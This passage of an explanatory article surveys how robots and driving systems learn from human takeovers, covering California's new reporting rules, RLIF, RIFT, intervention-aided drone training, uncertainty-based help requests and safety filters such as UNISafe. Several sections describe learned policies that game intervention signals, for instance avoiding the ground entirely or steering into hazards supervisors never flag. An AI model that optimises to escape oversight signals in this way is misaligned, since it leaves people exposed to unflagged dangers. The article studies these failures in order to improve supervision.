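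California has since abolished these reports. Rules approved on 28 April 2026 replace them with reports of system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven (California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that many disengagements were precautionary or routine and revealed little about safety. Companies must report the new measures monthly after a 120-day transition, which began when the rules took effect. If that was the day of approval, the transition ended in late August 2026.

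A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a system failure, which the California DMV describes as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove some correct judgements of danger. For example, it is unclear whether a takeover counts if the software is running normally but misjudges a cyclist's path. Companies can still log every takeover themselves, so the change mainly affects what outsiders can learn.

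The new rules should make the public record of immobilized vehicles more complete. The DMV previously learned of these incidents only through social media and news reports, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). San Francisco's transportation authority warned in 2023 that the reported incidents were probably a fraction of the total. Most reports concerned the late-night hours, when few people are on the streets to notice a stranded car, and many who do notice one would not think to call 911.

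### Measuring near-misses without a supervisor

A *proxy* is a measurement that stands in for a judgement of danger. One common proxy is *time to collision*, the distance to another object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 6 metres from a robot and the gap is shrinking by 4 metres per second, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. Engineers could flag every step where the time to collision is below 2 seconds. This would pick up some of the near-misses at the garage exit, because the measurement does not depend on a supervisor's attention or knowledge.

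Time to collision depends on the robot's sensors. A car behind a hedge has no measured time to collision until the sensors detect it, and by then the robot may have passed. The measure also raises false alarms. A robot that drives towards a wall and turns away at the last metre, as planned, will have a low time to collision on every trip.

California uses hard braking as another proxy. Companies must report whenever a car on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. The California DMV changed its earlier proposed threshold because it would have counted too many harmless manoeuvres, some of them signs of good driving. Each report gives the closing speed and the distance to the object that triggered the braking, so readers can calculate the time to collision. For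 example, an object 20 metres away with a closing speed of 10 metres per second is 2 seconds from collision.

The department dropped a plan to make companies explain what caused each event, because people would have had to review the events by hand. The California State Assembly says the braking reports apply only to vehicles with testing permits, so they leave out cars in commercial service.

Hard braking is also a selective signal, because a car brakes only for what its software recognises. The reports will include near-misses in which the car reacted late but omit those in which it did not react at all. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one incident, three of them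 drove into a closed section of Route 101. A passenger in an earlier incident, in May, said his car sped up as it went through the construction zone.

A car that speeds up does not trigger a braking report, and these cars had no driver who could take over. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but the DMV called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had entered zones with workers and equipment.

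## What does a policy learn when it is trained to avoid interventions?

An agent can learn from a takeover either to copy what the supervisor did or to avoid the situation that made the supervisor step in. These approaches use different parts of the log, and both leave gaps in what the agent learns about danger.

### Copying corrections or avoiding takeovers

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a road on a red signal. The supervisor takes over at second 4, brakes, backs the robot away from the kerb and then returns control. The episode is invented, but the last two columns show how two real methods would use it:

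| Second | In control | Action | Copying (HG-DAgger) | Penalty (RLIF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | Forward | Not used | 0 |
| 2 | Robot | Forward | Not used | 0 |
| 3 | Robot | Forward, to the edge of the kerb | Not used | −1 |
| 4 | Supervisor | Brake | Learn "brake" | 0 |
| 5 | Supervisor | Reverse | Learn "reverse" | 0 |
| 6 | Robot | Wait | Not used | 0 |

HG-DAgger trains only on the steps where the supervisor was in control, so the robot's own approach to the kerb never enters the training loss. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. All six steps enter the loss, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to incur as few penalties as possible.

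Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that copied the driver would also brake hard at the last moment, but it would do better to avoid the situation.

The penalty also affects earlier steps, because reinforcement learning estimates the total future reward of each action. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, an action that always leads to a penalty of −1 60 steps later has a value of −0.55, even though its immediate reward is 0. A policy trained on penalties could therefore learn that setting out with too little charge ends in a takeover, which could help the robot that runs out of battery halfway across a road.

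In one simulated task, a two-legged robot had to walk under a supervisor who scored only about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. The robot scored 12 when trained with HG-DAgger and 103 with RLIF. RLIF could do so much better because the simulated supervisor judged the robot's actions by a separate standard, which can be much better than the supervisor's own walking. When interventions came at random moments, RLIF scored only 19, so most of the useful information was in their timing. Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a real person supervising a robot arm, which learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in about 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate.

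They prove a limit on how far RLIF's policy can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(J, C) + δε / (1 − γ)

J is the shortfall of a policy that meets the standard the supervisor judges by, and C is the shortfall of the supervisor's own control. The limit for copying uses C in place of the minimum of J and C. The supervisor steps in when an action is worse than their own by more than δ. ε measures how often the trained policy departs from the supervisor's choices, and γ is the discount factor. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.2, a strict supervisor (δ = 0.1) adds 2 to the limit, out of a possible total reward of 100. A tolerant supervisor (δ = 2) adds 40, which makes the guarantee weak.

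Newer systems often combine the two approaches. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the HIL-SERL method stores the supervisor's corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover, with the largest share on the last step. It penalizes only the first few takeovers in each episode so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for finishing the task.

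### Many policies avoid every intervention

Pronovost and colleagues analyse what happens when avoiding interventions is the only goal. Let φ(s, a) be the probability that the supervisor intervenes when the agent takes action a in state s, and let d(s, a) be the agent's visitation distribution. The expected rate of interventions is

I(d) = Σ d(s, a) × φ(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. This is linear in d, so an equal mixture of two visitation distributions has a rate exactly halfway between theirs.

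If the agent can follow any policy, including ones that choose actions at random, the possible visitation distributions form a *polytope*, a shape with corners and flat sides, such as a triangle or a cube. A linear quantity is always lowest on a *face* of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or a whole side.

Suppose a robot chooses one of three routes at the start of each trip. Supervisors stop it on 81% of trips over a busy crossing. They never stop it on a path through a park, or when it circles its depot and delivers nothing. A policy sets how often the robot takes each route. The intervention rate is 0.81 times the share of trips over the crossing, so it is zero for any policy that avoids the crossing. By this measure, a robot that never delivers anything is as good as one that always takes the park path.

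Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face:

sup ⟨d − d′, r\*⟩, for d and d′ on the face,

where r\* is the true reward and the brackets mean a sum over states and actions. A smaller difference means more informative interventions. If a delivery is worth 1, the difference in the example is 1. If supervisors also stopped robots that circled the depot, only the park corner would remain, and the difference would be 0. Avoiding interventions would then be enough to solve the task.

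Pronovost and colleagues demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Their simulated supervisor stopped the craft if it descended too fast near the ground. The policy trained with RLIF learned to avoid these stops by staying away from the ground altogether.

Their own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), also uses a *prior policy*, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations. At each step, RIFT's policy earns

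−φ(s, a) − ω × D(π, π₀),

where π is the new policy, π₀ is the prior, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much their action probabilities differ), and ω sets how much that difference matters. If ω is very small, the policy avoids interventions first. Among the actions that remain, it then earns a reward of log π₀(a | s), which favours what the prior would do. An action that the prior takes half the time earns −0.7, and one that it takes 1% of the time earns −4.6. RLIF has no such preference, so it ends up with the most random policy that still avoids interventions.

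In the lander test, RIFT learned to land. In other tests, Pronovost and colleagues made the simulated supervisor less reliable:

| Supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Intervenes at once | 62% | 99% |
| Intervenes 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 99% of good runs needlessly | 59% | 61% |

RIFT did much better, except when needless stops ended almost every good run and the agent therefore rarely reached the later part of the task.

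The comparison probably makes RLIF look weaker than it would be in practice. Pronovost and colleagues allowed only emergency stops, whereas the original method lets the supervisor take control for a few steps and adds those steps to the training data. They also ran no tests with human supervisors. Still, the main conclusion follows from the geometry, because if several policies avoid all interventions, the interventions cannot show which of them is best.

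### Safe places and unlabelled hazards

If supervisors never intervene at a hazard, for whatever reason, φ is zero there, so the hazard looks exactly as good as a safe street. This is an inference from the formula, but one of the lander experiments illustrates it. When the supervisor used only horizontal criteria to decide when to intervene, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which these interventions did not cover.

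An unlabelled hazard can even look better than a safe place. Suppose the robot now has three routes: the busy crossing, the park path and the garage exit where cars reverse. As in the earlier invented log, supervisors stop the robot on 81% of trips over the crossing and 0.9% of trips past the garage exit. They also stop it on 2% of trips through the park, although the park is safe. The prior policy takes the crossing on 50% of trips, the park on 40% and the garage exit on 10%.

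For a single choice like this one, RIFT's objective has an exact solution. Each route's probability is proportional to its prior probability times e^(−φ/ω), which gives:

| Policy | Crossing | Park | Garage exit | Interventions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 50% | 40% | 10% | 41 |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 31% | 55% | 14% | 26 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | under 1% | 78% | 22% | 1.8 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.01 | 0% | 57% | 43% | 1.5 |
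| RIFT, ω = 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.9 |

Interventions fall with each row, while the share of trips past the garage exit rises. The share of trips through either hazard drops from 60% to 22% and then climbs to 100%. An engineer who judged the robot only by its intervention rate would choose the last row, where every trip is dangerous. If supervisors never stopped the robot needlessly in the park, the robot would go through the park instead when ω is very small.

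A prior policy can partly fix this problem. If the demonstrators knew about the reversing cars, they would have avoided the garage exit, and the prior would give it a low probability. This would bias RIFT against the exit even without interventions there. If the demonstrators did not know about the cars, the prior would reproduce their mistake. The prior has no data for a tram crossing where nobody has driven a robot, so it has to extrapolate there, as a veto model does.

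Pronovost and colleagues tested a prior trained only to avoid interventions, so it contained no independent information. It succeeded in nearly 50% of runs, and RIFT then hardly changed its success rate. They also prove that no rule for choosing among intervention-free policies works for every task. If at least two such policies have different visitation distributions, some true reward makes the chosen one worse than another.

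RIFT's success with a supervisor who missed 99% of the steps does not show that it could handle the garage exit. Those misses were random and independent, so a craft that stayed in a forbidden region for 100 steps would still have a 63% chance of being stopped. They also reduced every expected penalty by the same factor, so the worst actions still had the largest ones. Real supervisors may recognise one hazard nearly every time and another almost never, which can give the worse hazard the smaller expected penalty.

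A policy can also become too cautious. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) warns that subtracting a predicted probability of takeover from the reward can make a robot hand avoid harmless positions in open space that no operator had flagged. Its method instead uses the prediction to adjust the policy's updates and leaves the task reward unchanged.

### Early takeovers and deeper danger

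A supervisor who steps in early keeps the agent out of the states where it most needs to know how to recover. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, tested what happens when that supervisor is removed. They trained a simulated drone to fly through a 10-metre square containing walls and buckets. A simulated supervisor took over when a collision seemed likely. It had learned when to intervene from people who had supervised the same kind of drone.

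The researchers subtracted 5 from the drone's reward for every step under the supervisor's control. In one version of their method, the policy learned only from the steps it controlled. The penalty still influenced the steps before a takeover, but the policy got no training on what to do afterwards. A second version also trained the drone to copy the supervisor during takeovers.

The two versions differed greatly once the supervisor was gone:

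| Training method | Test flights that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Copying recorded expert flights | 40% |
| Expert corrections on the drone's own flights (DAgger) | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning from actual collisions | 22.5% |
| Avoiding interventions only | 42% |
| Avoiding and copying interventions | 0% |

The penalty-only drone performed acceptably with the supervisor present, but without one it collided about as often as the drone that had only copied recorded flights. Wang and colleagues explain that its policy was likely to malfunction in places where the supervisor would normally have been in control.

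The corrections gave the drone examples of how to get out of trouble, but only from the point where the supervisor took over. If the supervisor always turns the drone away two metres from a wall, the data contain no recovery from half a metre, even though a gust of wind could put the drone there. To cover such states, someone would have to let the drone get closer before taking over, or create them in a simulator.

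### Rarer interventions and forgotten hazards

As a policy improves, supervisors intervene less. Luo and colleagues observed this when they used RLIF to train a simulated robot hand to turn a pen, and took it as a sign that the interventions carried useful information. But with fewer interventions, new data also contain less information about danger, and each additional danger label takes more supervision time, as in Pong.

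An agent can also forget what it has learned. Neural networks are prone to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new examples changes the connections that produced the right answers to old ones. An agent that has stopped approaching a hazard gets no more examples of it to correct the forgetting.

Saunders and colleagues found strong evidence of forgetting in Pong. Even after their agent had learned the game under the Blocker's supervision, it still tried to enter the forbidden zone about once in 80 episodes. The researchers then switched learning off, and also tested the agent with its most likely action at every step instead of a random choice:

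| How the agent chose actions | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its own probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most likely action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing random choice did not reduce the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, so random choice was not the main cause. The attempts fell only when learning stopped. While the agent was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. It seems to have forgotten the danger, tried the action again, received a penalty and relearned to avoid it.

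The Blocker stopped all these attempts. In a comparison without blocking, agents could cause catastrophes but received a large penalty for each one. Their catastrophe rate fell but did not appear to reach zero in any of the three games. Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting in Pong but not in the other two games. In Space Invaders, the algorithm capped all penalties at −1, so the penalty may have been too small.

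The Pong agent trained on recent experience, without a large store of old examples. RLIF and RIFT can reuse earlier interventions, which should reduce forgetting, but a store of limited size eventually discards them. Suppose supervisors intervene 1,000 times in the first 100,000 steps and never again. After a million steps, a store that keeps everything contains one intervention per 1,000 steps, down from one per 100, and a store that keeps only the latest 500,000 steps contains none.

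Engineers could keep all the danger labels permanently and train on them more often than they occur in the log. This preserves the agent's knowledge of old hazards but adds nothing about new ones. Engineers could also stop training before deployment, as in the columns with learning off, but then the agent could no longer adapt.

### When selective data work well

Data that cover only an agent's own mistakes can still be very useful. The drone trained both to avoid interventions and to copy them had no collisions in its tests, even though its training data contained no examples of collisions. It also kept further from obstacles than the drone trained on actual collisions. A supervisor who steps in before every crash can evidently supply enough information for a drone to learn to avoid familiar obstacles.

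In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) show that interventions can also be more efficient than full demonstrations. They trained a two-armed robot to do household tasks such as folding towels and packing boxes. A monitor compared the camera images and the robot's planned movements with examples from the training data. It handed control to a person when the images and plans stopped matching the examples, and returned control to the robot once its plans matched them again.

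The results are averages over seven tasks, with 25 attempts per task. The extra time is what each method added to the same initial demonstrations:

| Training data | Success | Extra recorded control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Two rounds of interventions, person decides when | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
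| Two rounds of interventions, AutoIntervene decides when | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

AutoIntervene used about 74% less extra human control time than the full demonstrations and achieved a much higher success rate. Tang and Zhi explain that full demonstrations spend much of their time on things the robot can already do, while interventions concentrate on its failures. The control time doesn't include the time a person spent standing by.

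Both studies also discarded some of their most serious failures. The simulated supervisor prevented only about 95% of the drone's collisions, and Wang and colleagues dropped the episodes where it still collided so that the drone would learn from interventions alone. Tang and Zhi kept corrections only from attempts that ended in success. This is a sensible way to avoid copying failed corrections, but in a dangerous setting it would remove the cases where a person intervened too late.

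Neither study tested its trained policy on kinds of hazard missing from its data. Wang and colleagues tested the drone on ten new layouts, but generated them in the same way as the 90 training layouts, with the same three kinds of obstacle. In the final result, the drone had no collisions in 50 flights, five on each new layout. Even if those flights were independent, the true collision rate could be as high as about 6%. In the real-world tests, a supervisor was always ready to take over, so the researchers could not measure how often the drone would have crashed without one.

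Tang and Zhi tested their robot on the same tasks it had practised. In a separate test of the monitor, they moved a box by 5 centimetres during the task. The monitor handed over control after all ten resulting failures and raised no false alarms in ten normal runs. This is promising evidence that the monitor can detect when a familiar task goes wrong, but the robot did not have to handle an unfamiliar danger on its own.

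A stricter test would add an obstacle that never appeared in training, such as a thin wire that the drone's depth camera barely detects. Researchers could run this test in simulation without a supervisor and compare the drone trained on interventions with one trained on more varied demonstrations. They would need to count collisions with the wire separately, because an average across all obstacles could hide them if the drone avoids walls and buckets well.

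## Can a system recognise where its intervention data run out?

A veto model outputs a danger probability for both the busy crossing and the tram crossing, even though no robot has visited the tram crossing. An engineer can't tell from the probabilities alone which one is based on data. One remedy is to estimate separately how unfamiliar a state is. If the unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the action or calls the supervisor. This doesn't require anyone to have encountered the hazard before.

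### Five veto models

A common method is to train several networks, known as an *ensemble*, on the same log. Each network starts from different random weights, and engineers often give each one a different random sample of the rows. Where the log has many similar rows, every network has to fit them, so the outputs end up close together. Where it has none, training does nothing to bring the outputs together, and they may differ widely. Researchers call this spread *ensemble disagreement*. With five veto models, it might look like this (the outputs are invented):

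| State | Outputs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy crossing | 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Tram crossing | 0.05, 0.20, 0.30, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

If the system blocks whenever the average is above 0.5, it stops the robot at the busy crossing but lets it onto the tram tracks. If it also calls a supervisor whenever the standard deviation is above 0.1, it asks for help at the tram crossing.

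The models can all give the same prediction even when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a crossing is dangerous on half of all visits, for reasons the camera can't show. With enough data, all five models output 0.5, and more data of the same kind would not change that. Researchers call this uncertainty *aleatoric*, and call uncertainty that comes from a lack of data *epistemic*.

### Asking for help within a budget

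*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses disagreement within an ensemble of policies, rather than veto models, to decide when a robot that learns by imitation should ask for help. The robot asks when the policies' proposed actions vary a lot, which marks the state as novel, and also in familiar states where it seems unlikely to succeed. For example, a robot that feeds people may have brought a spoon close to someone's mouth many times, but that movement still leaves little room for error. The risk score is 1 minus the estimated probability of reaching the goal, with later success counting for less.

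The supervisor sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing the share of steps on which the robot should ask for help. If the share is 1%, each threshold is set so that 1% of the states the robot has already visited score above it. Either score can trigger a request, so the robot might ask on up to 2% of similar steps. These thresholds reflect how much time the supervisor has, not how much danger there is. If 5% of the steps were dangerous, the robot would not ask for help on at least three in five of the dangerous ones.

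ThriftyDAgger saves supervisors' time. In one study, ten people each ran three simulated peg-inserting robots while doing a separate concentration task. ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58% compared with the next best method. But its risk score measures failure at the task, which can be a poor guide to harm. At the garage exit in the invented log, drivers usually brake in time and about 99 in 100 trips end in a delivery, so the estimated risk would be only about 1%.

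MBHI, also from 2021, is the system in which Xu and colleagues applied an ensemble of four Blockers to predicted future states. It averages the Blockers' danger probabilities at each step of an imagined path and blocks the current action if the highest average exceeds a preset threshold. It does not use the spread between the Blockers. With the outputs in the table and a threshold of 0.5, MBHI would let the robot onto the tram tracks.

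MBHI gives the agent a bonus for going where its models of how the environment behaves disagree, so that it explores unfamiliar places sooner instead of treating them with caution. The bonus shrinks where the Blockers predict danger, which is sensible if they have learned to detect the hazard, as they had in the tests. But the agent would earn almost the full bonus for approaching an unfamiliar hazard that the Blockers misclassified as safe.

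### Does unfamiliar mean in need of help?

How unfamiliar a state is doesn't always match how dangerous it is. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give two examples from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front suddenly turned right and the expert supervisor thought an intervention was necessary, but the ensemble's disagreement was too low to trigger a request. In the other, disagreement triggered a request on a curve that the agent could already handle.

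Their own method, AIM, learns when to request help by comparing the agent's actions with the expert's. In states where the expert was in control, a network learns to output −1 for the expert's action and +1 for the agent's action if the two differ by enough. Training also passes these values back to earlier steps, so that the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. It does so when the output is in the top 5% of outputs for states it has already visited, which is again a quota.

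Cai and colleagues compared AIM with ThriftyDAgger and with Ensemble-DAgger, an earlier method that asks for help when disagreement is high. Each method could use up to 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The results average the best versions from five training runs:

| Method | Success at driving | Success at crossing a grid of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 84% | 78% |
| AIM | 82% | 63% |
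| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 42% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 60% | 38% |

In the grid, AIM used about 400 expert steps, while the other two methods used all 2,000. In driving states where the expert would brake or turn hard, AIM's agent differed from the expert less often than the other methods' agents did.

This is good evidence that novelty can be a wasteful reason to ask for help. It is weaker evidence about human supervisors, because the expert was a trained neural network. During the first two runs of training, which AIM learned from, this expert intervened whenever the agent's action differed enough from its own. The test suited AIM, which assumes this rule, but real people may follow another. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the quality of the robot's current action hardly predicted when people stepped in.

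AIM doesn't solve the problem of missing data either. Its network wasn't trained on the tram crossing, so its output there is unreliable. At the garage exit, an expert who didn't know about the cars would drive on, and the network would learn that driving on needs no help.

### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

A request for help can come too late. If disagreement rises only once the robot is on the tram tracks, stopping to wait for a supervisor is one of the worst things it could do. It needs to turn away earlier, while still in familiar territory.

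*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a *safety filter* designed to do this. A safety filter is a program that checks each action a robot proposes and replaces it if necessary. UNISafe relies on a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how each action will change that state.

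Apart from a discount factor used in training, the filter gives each latent state z the value

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. The margin ℓ(z) is negative if z is itself a failure. V(z) is therefore the worst margin the robot will meet from z onwards, even if it does its best to stay safe. Suppose that a delivery robot needs three metres to stop and is two metres from the kerb. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so ℓ is positive, but every action takes the robot over the kerb, so V is negative. The filter replaces an action if the next state's value would be close to zero or below it.

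All of this relies on the world model's predictions, which can be badly wrong. Seo and colleagues describe a simulated car that has to avoid two regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the world model simulated the car driving into that region, its prediction put the car in a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions would learn that entering the region is harmless.

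UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten smaller networks that also predict the next latent state. Their disagreement u changes the margin to

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where ε is the threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the step counts as a failure, even if the world model predicts that it is safe. Since V looks ahead, the filter also steers the robot away from states where it could no longer avoid unfamiliar ones.

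Each of these networks predicts a range of outcomes, and UNISafe calculates

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If every network expects the same noise, both terms are equal and u is zero. If each network is confident but they expect different outcomes, the first term is much larger. So u measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the aleatoric kind.

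Seo and colleagues set ε with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for choosing thresholds from examples held back from training. For one task with a simulated robot arm, they held back 100 runs from the same source as the training data. For each run, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its steps stayed below, and they set ε to the 96th smallest of these 100 values. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of keeping 95% of its steps at or below ε.

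This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not show what share of unfamiliar hazards the filter will catch, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar examples.

### Tests with few examples of danger

One test comes close to the situation of a company whose supervisors always step in early. A simulated car had to avoid a round obstacle. The training data contained 1,000 expert runs that never entered a state from which a collision was unavoidable, plus a varying number of random runs, some of which did. The table gives *balanced accuracy*, the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe ones, so 0.50 is no better than guessing:

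| Random runs added | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter without uncertainty | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| UNISafe | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no examples of danger in the data, the ordinary filter was useless and UNISafe was fairly good. Ten random runs raised the ordinary filter's score from 0.50 to 0.79, so even a few examples of danger help a lot. UNISafe's advantage disappeared at 500 random runs, when about 9% of the states in the data were unsafe.

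The results also depended on the threshold. In a related test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe's balanced accuracy was 0.94. Making the threshold more lenient by 0.3 reduced it to 0.71.

In the car experiments, the car could safely drive off the edge of the map, but the data contained no examples from there, so UNISafe would have treated leaving the map as a failure. The researchers switched off the penalty there, which required knowing from outside the data that the area was safe. An engineer often won't know that about an unfamiliar street.

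### The cost in caution

In the task with the simulated arm, the robot had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The results cover 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7.2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 37.7% |

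UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the ordinary filter, but replaced about five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. With a different policy, trained to imitate safe runs, UNISafe cut failures from 51% to 15% but left 28% of attempts unfinished, while the ordinary filter left 7% unfinished.

The training data for this task included successes and failures. The researchers also trained a version on successful runs only, about half as many runs in total, so that it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. This version failed on 28% of attempts, hardly better than the ordinary filter's 30%. Detecting unfamiliar states evidently did not make up for the lack of labelled failures in this more complicated task.

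The clearest success was on a real robot that played Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 sequences of actions that had previously made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of replays with the ordinary filter and 8% with UNISafe.

False alarms are a bigger problem when each one needs a person. If 5% of ordinary steps triggered a call, about 100 robots in a fleet of 2,000 would be waiting for a supervisor at any moment. UNISafe avoids most of these calls by choosing a replacement action itself. A further version halts and asks for a human only if the replacement would also lead somewhere unfamiliar. In the Jenga task, this version carried on when the target block was a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images. Halting is reasonable in this task, but it would not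 protect a robot already on tram tracks.

### Hazards that the sensors do not show

Some dangerous states produce the same robot sensor readings as safe ones. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, studied this problem with a robot arm and two cooking tasks.

In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. A filter with only a colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20 trials. One that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. The colour-only filter did intervene, often earlier than necessary, but its action left the pan on the hotplate.

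An accuracy score would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier that used the colour images was right about overheating 87% of the time, mainly because most moments were safe. In information terms, the colour images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80% for the infrared images.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once. The training data had included full and empty bottles in equal numbers, so the images were familiar, and nothing in them would have made the members of an ensemble trained on the same images disagree.

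Kim and colleagues found partial remedies for both tasks. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images from colour ones. Using only the colour camera, the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though at more variable temperatures than the filter with the infrared camera. For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to choose a stricter threshold for each model. The robot then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle under either model. But the colour-only model was now so cautious that it allowed the robot to pour from an empty bottle only 18% of the time, compared with 60% for the model with touch. Both remedies required the researchers to know what was hidden, and the second also required examples of the accident.

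### When every model is wrong

An ensemble can also miss a hazard in a place no robot has visited, because all its models may make the same mistake. If tram tracks set into the road look like flat pavement, the five veto models might output 0.03, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The standard deviation is 0.01, the same as at the busy crossing, so the system would let the robot through without calling anyone. The models' agreement shows only that they extrapolate in the same way, which is quite likely if they share a design and a training log. The Road Runner Blocker was a single network, so its failure doesn't show whether an ensemble would have disagreed.

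Models with different designs can share a mistake too. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested eleven vision-language models on 250 pictures of a robot breaking a safety rule and 250 of it keeping to the rule. The best model caught 56.4% of the violations and correctly classed 95.2% of the safe pictures as safe. Four of the others caught 1.6%, 1.2%, 0% and 0% of violations. An ensemble of those four would have agreed that the robot was safe in at least 97% of the pictures of violations.

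Tabbara and colleagues also tested a safety filter that follows written instructions about which objects to avoid. The filter used a large model already trained on many images and texts, and it did not measure unfamiliarity. When the objects were new to the filter, the rate of collisions with the forbidden object rose from 26% to 52% in a grasping task and from 38% to 56% in a wiping task. The earlier training gave the filter some ability to handle new objects, but not enough to rely on.

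### Familiar hazards labelled safe

Novelty detection cannot find a hazard that supervisors have repeatedly labelled safe, such as the garage exit. Five veto models trained on the invented log might agree closely there and all be wrong, with outputs of 0.007, 0.008, 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011.

A novelty score computed only from states and actions doesn't use the labels, so it would stay the same if every 0 at the garage exit were changed to a 1. Disagreement between veto models depends on the labels, but it measures whether the models learned the same thing from them, not whether the labels are true. With correct labels, the five outputs would cluster near 1 instead of near 0, and the spread could be just as small. More visits would bring the models even closer together. Seo and colleagues similarly warn that world models can make wrong predictions even where the data are familiar.

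Relying on novelty could make this problem worse by changing where supervisors look. If supervisors stop watching constantly and respond only to requests, they will watch unfamiliar places more often and the garage exit almost never. The log would then lose even the nine danger labels that every 1,000 visits used to produce.

A company could also have supervisors watch a random 5% of familiar steps. But if supervisors recognise the danger at the garage exit only 1% of the time, they would produce about one danger label every 2,000 visits.

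## Can one intervention supply labels for the states around it?

A supervisor who stops a robot two metres from the kerb would almost certainly have stopped it at one metre too, but the log records only the stop at two metres. Because danger labels are scarce and expensive, several research groups have tried to make each intervention supply labels for more states. One approach attaches the supervisor's correction to the states the robot was about to enter. Another puts the robot in new scenes, lets it make mistakes there, and adapts a recorded human recovery to each mistake.

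### Labels for the next few steps

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, take the first approach. Their method, PPL, works like this:

1. The agent proposes an action, and a program predicts where the agent would be after each of the next ten steps (one second) if it kept repeating that action.
2. The supervisor sees the predicted path as a line of dots on the screen, and takes over if it leads to a crash or off the road.
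3. At every step under the supervisor's control, the system stores the state and the supervisor's action, as HG-DAgger does.
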